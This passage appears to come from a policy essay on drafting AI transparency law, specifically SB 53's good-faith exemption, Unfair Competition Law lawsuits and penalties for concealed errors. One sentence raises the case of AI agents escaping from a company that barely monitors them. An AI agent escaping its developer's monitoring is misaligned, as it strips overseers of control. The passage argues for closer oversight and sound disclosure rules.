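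Better drafting of the law could remove much of the temptation to withhold information. The law could require specific facts from every developer, such as each test, its result and the number of incidents, so that leaving one out would itself be a violation. Judgements, such as a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, need more protection. The law shouldn't penalise a developer for an honest judgement that turns out to be wrong, provided the developer published the evidence and any serious disagreement among its staff.

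SB 53 has an exemption for good-faith statements, but it doesn't clearly protect a developer from a lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law over the same statements. A legislature could extend the exemption to such lawsuits for statements in the documents it requires, without protecting statements in advertising or interviews. Prosecutors would lose some of their leverage, so the change would be justified only if the required documents became much more detailed.

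A good-faith exemption can also reward ignorance, because a company that barely monitors its agents may sincerely believe that none has escaped. SB 53 exempts a good-faith statement only if it was reasonable under the circumstances, and courts should read this as requiring the company to have looked for evidence that it was wrong.

Developers also need to be able to correct an honest mistake without being penalized. If Tarn Labs finds that it miscounted the useful laboratory plans in its planning exercise, it should be able to publish the right number within, say, 30 days and pay nothing. If it finds the mistake and keeps quiet, the penalty should be much higher than for the original error, and should rise with the company's turnover.
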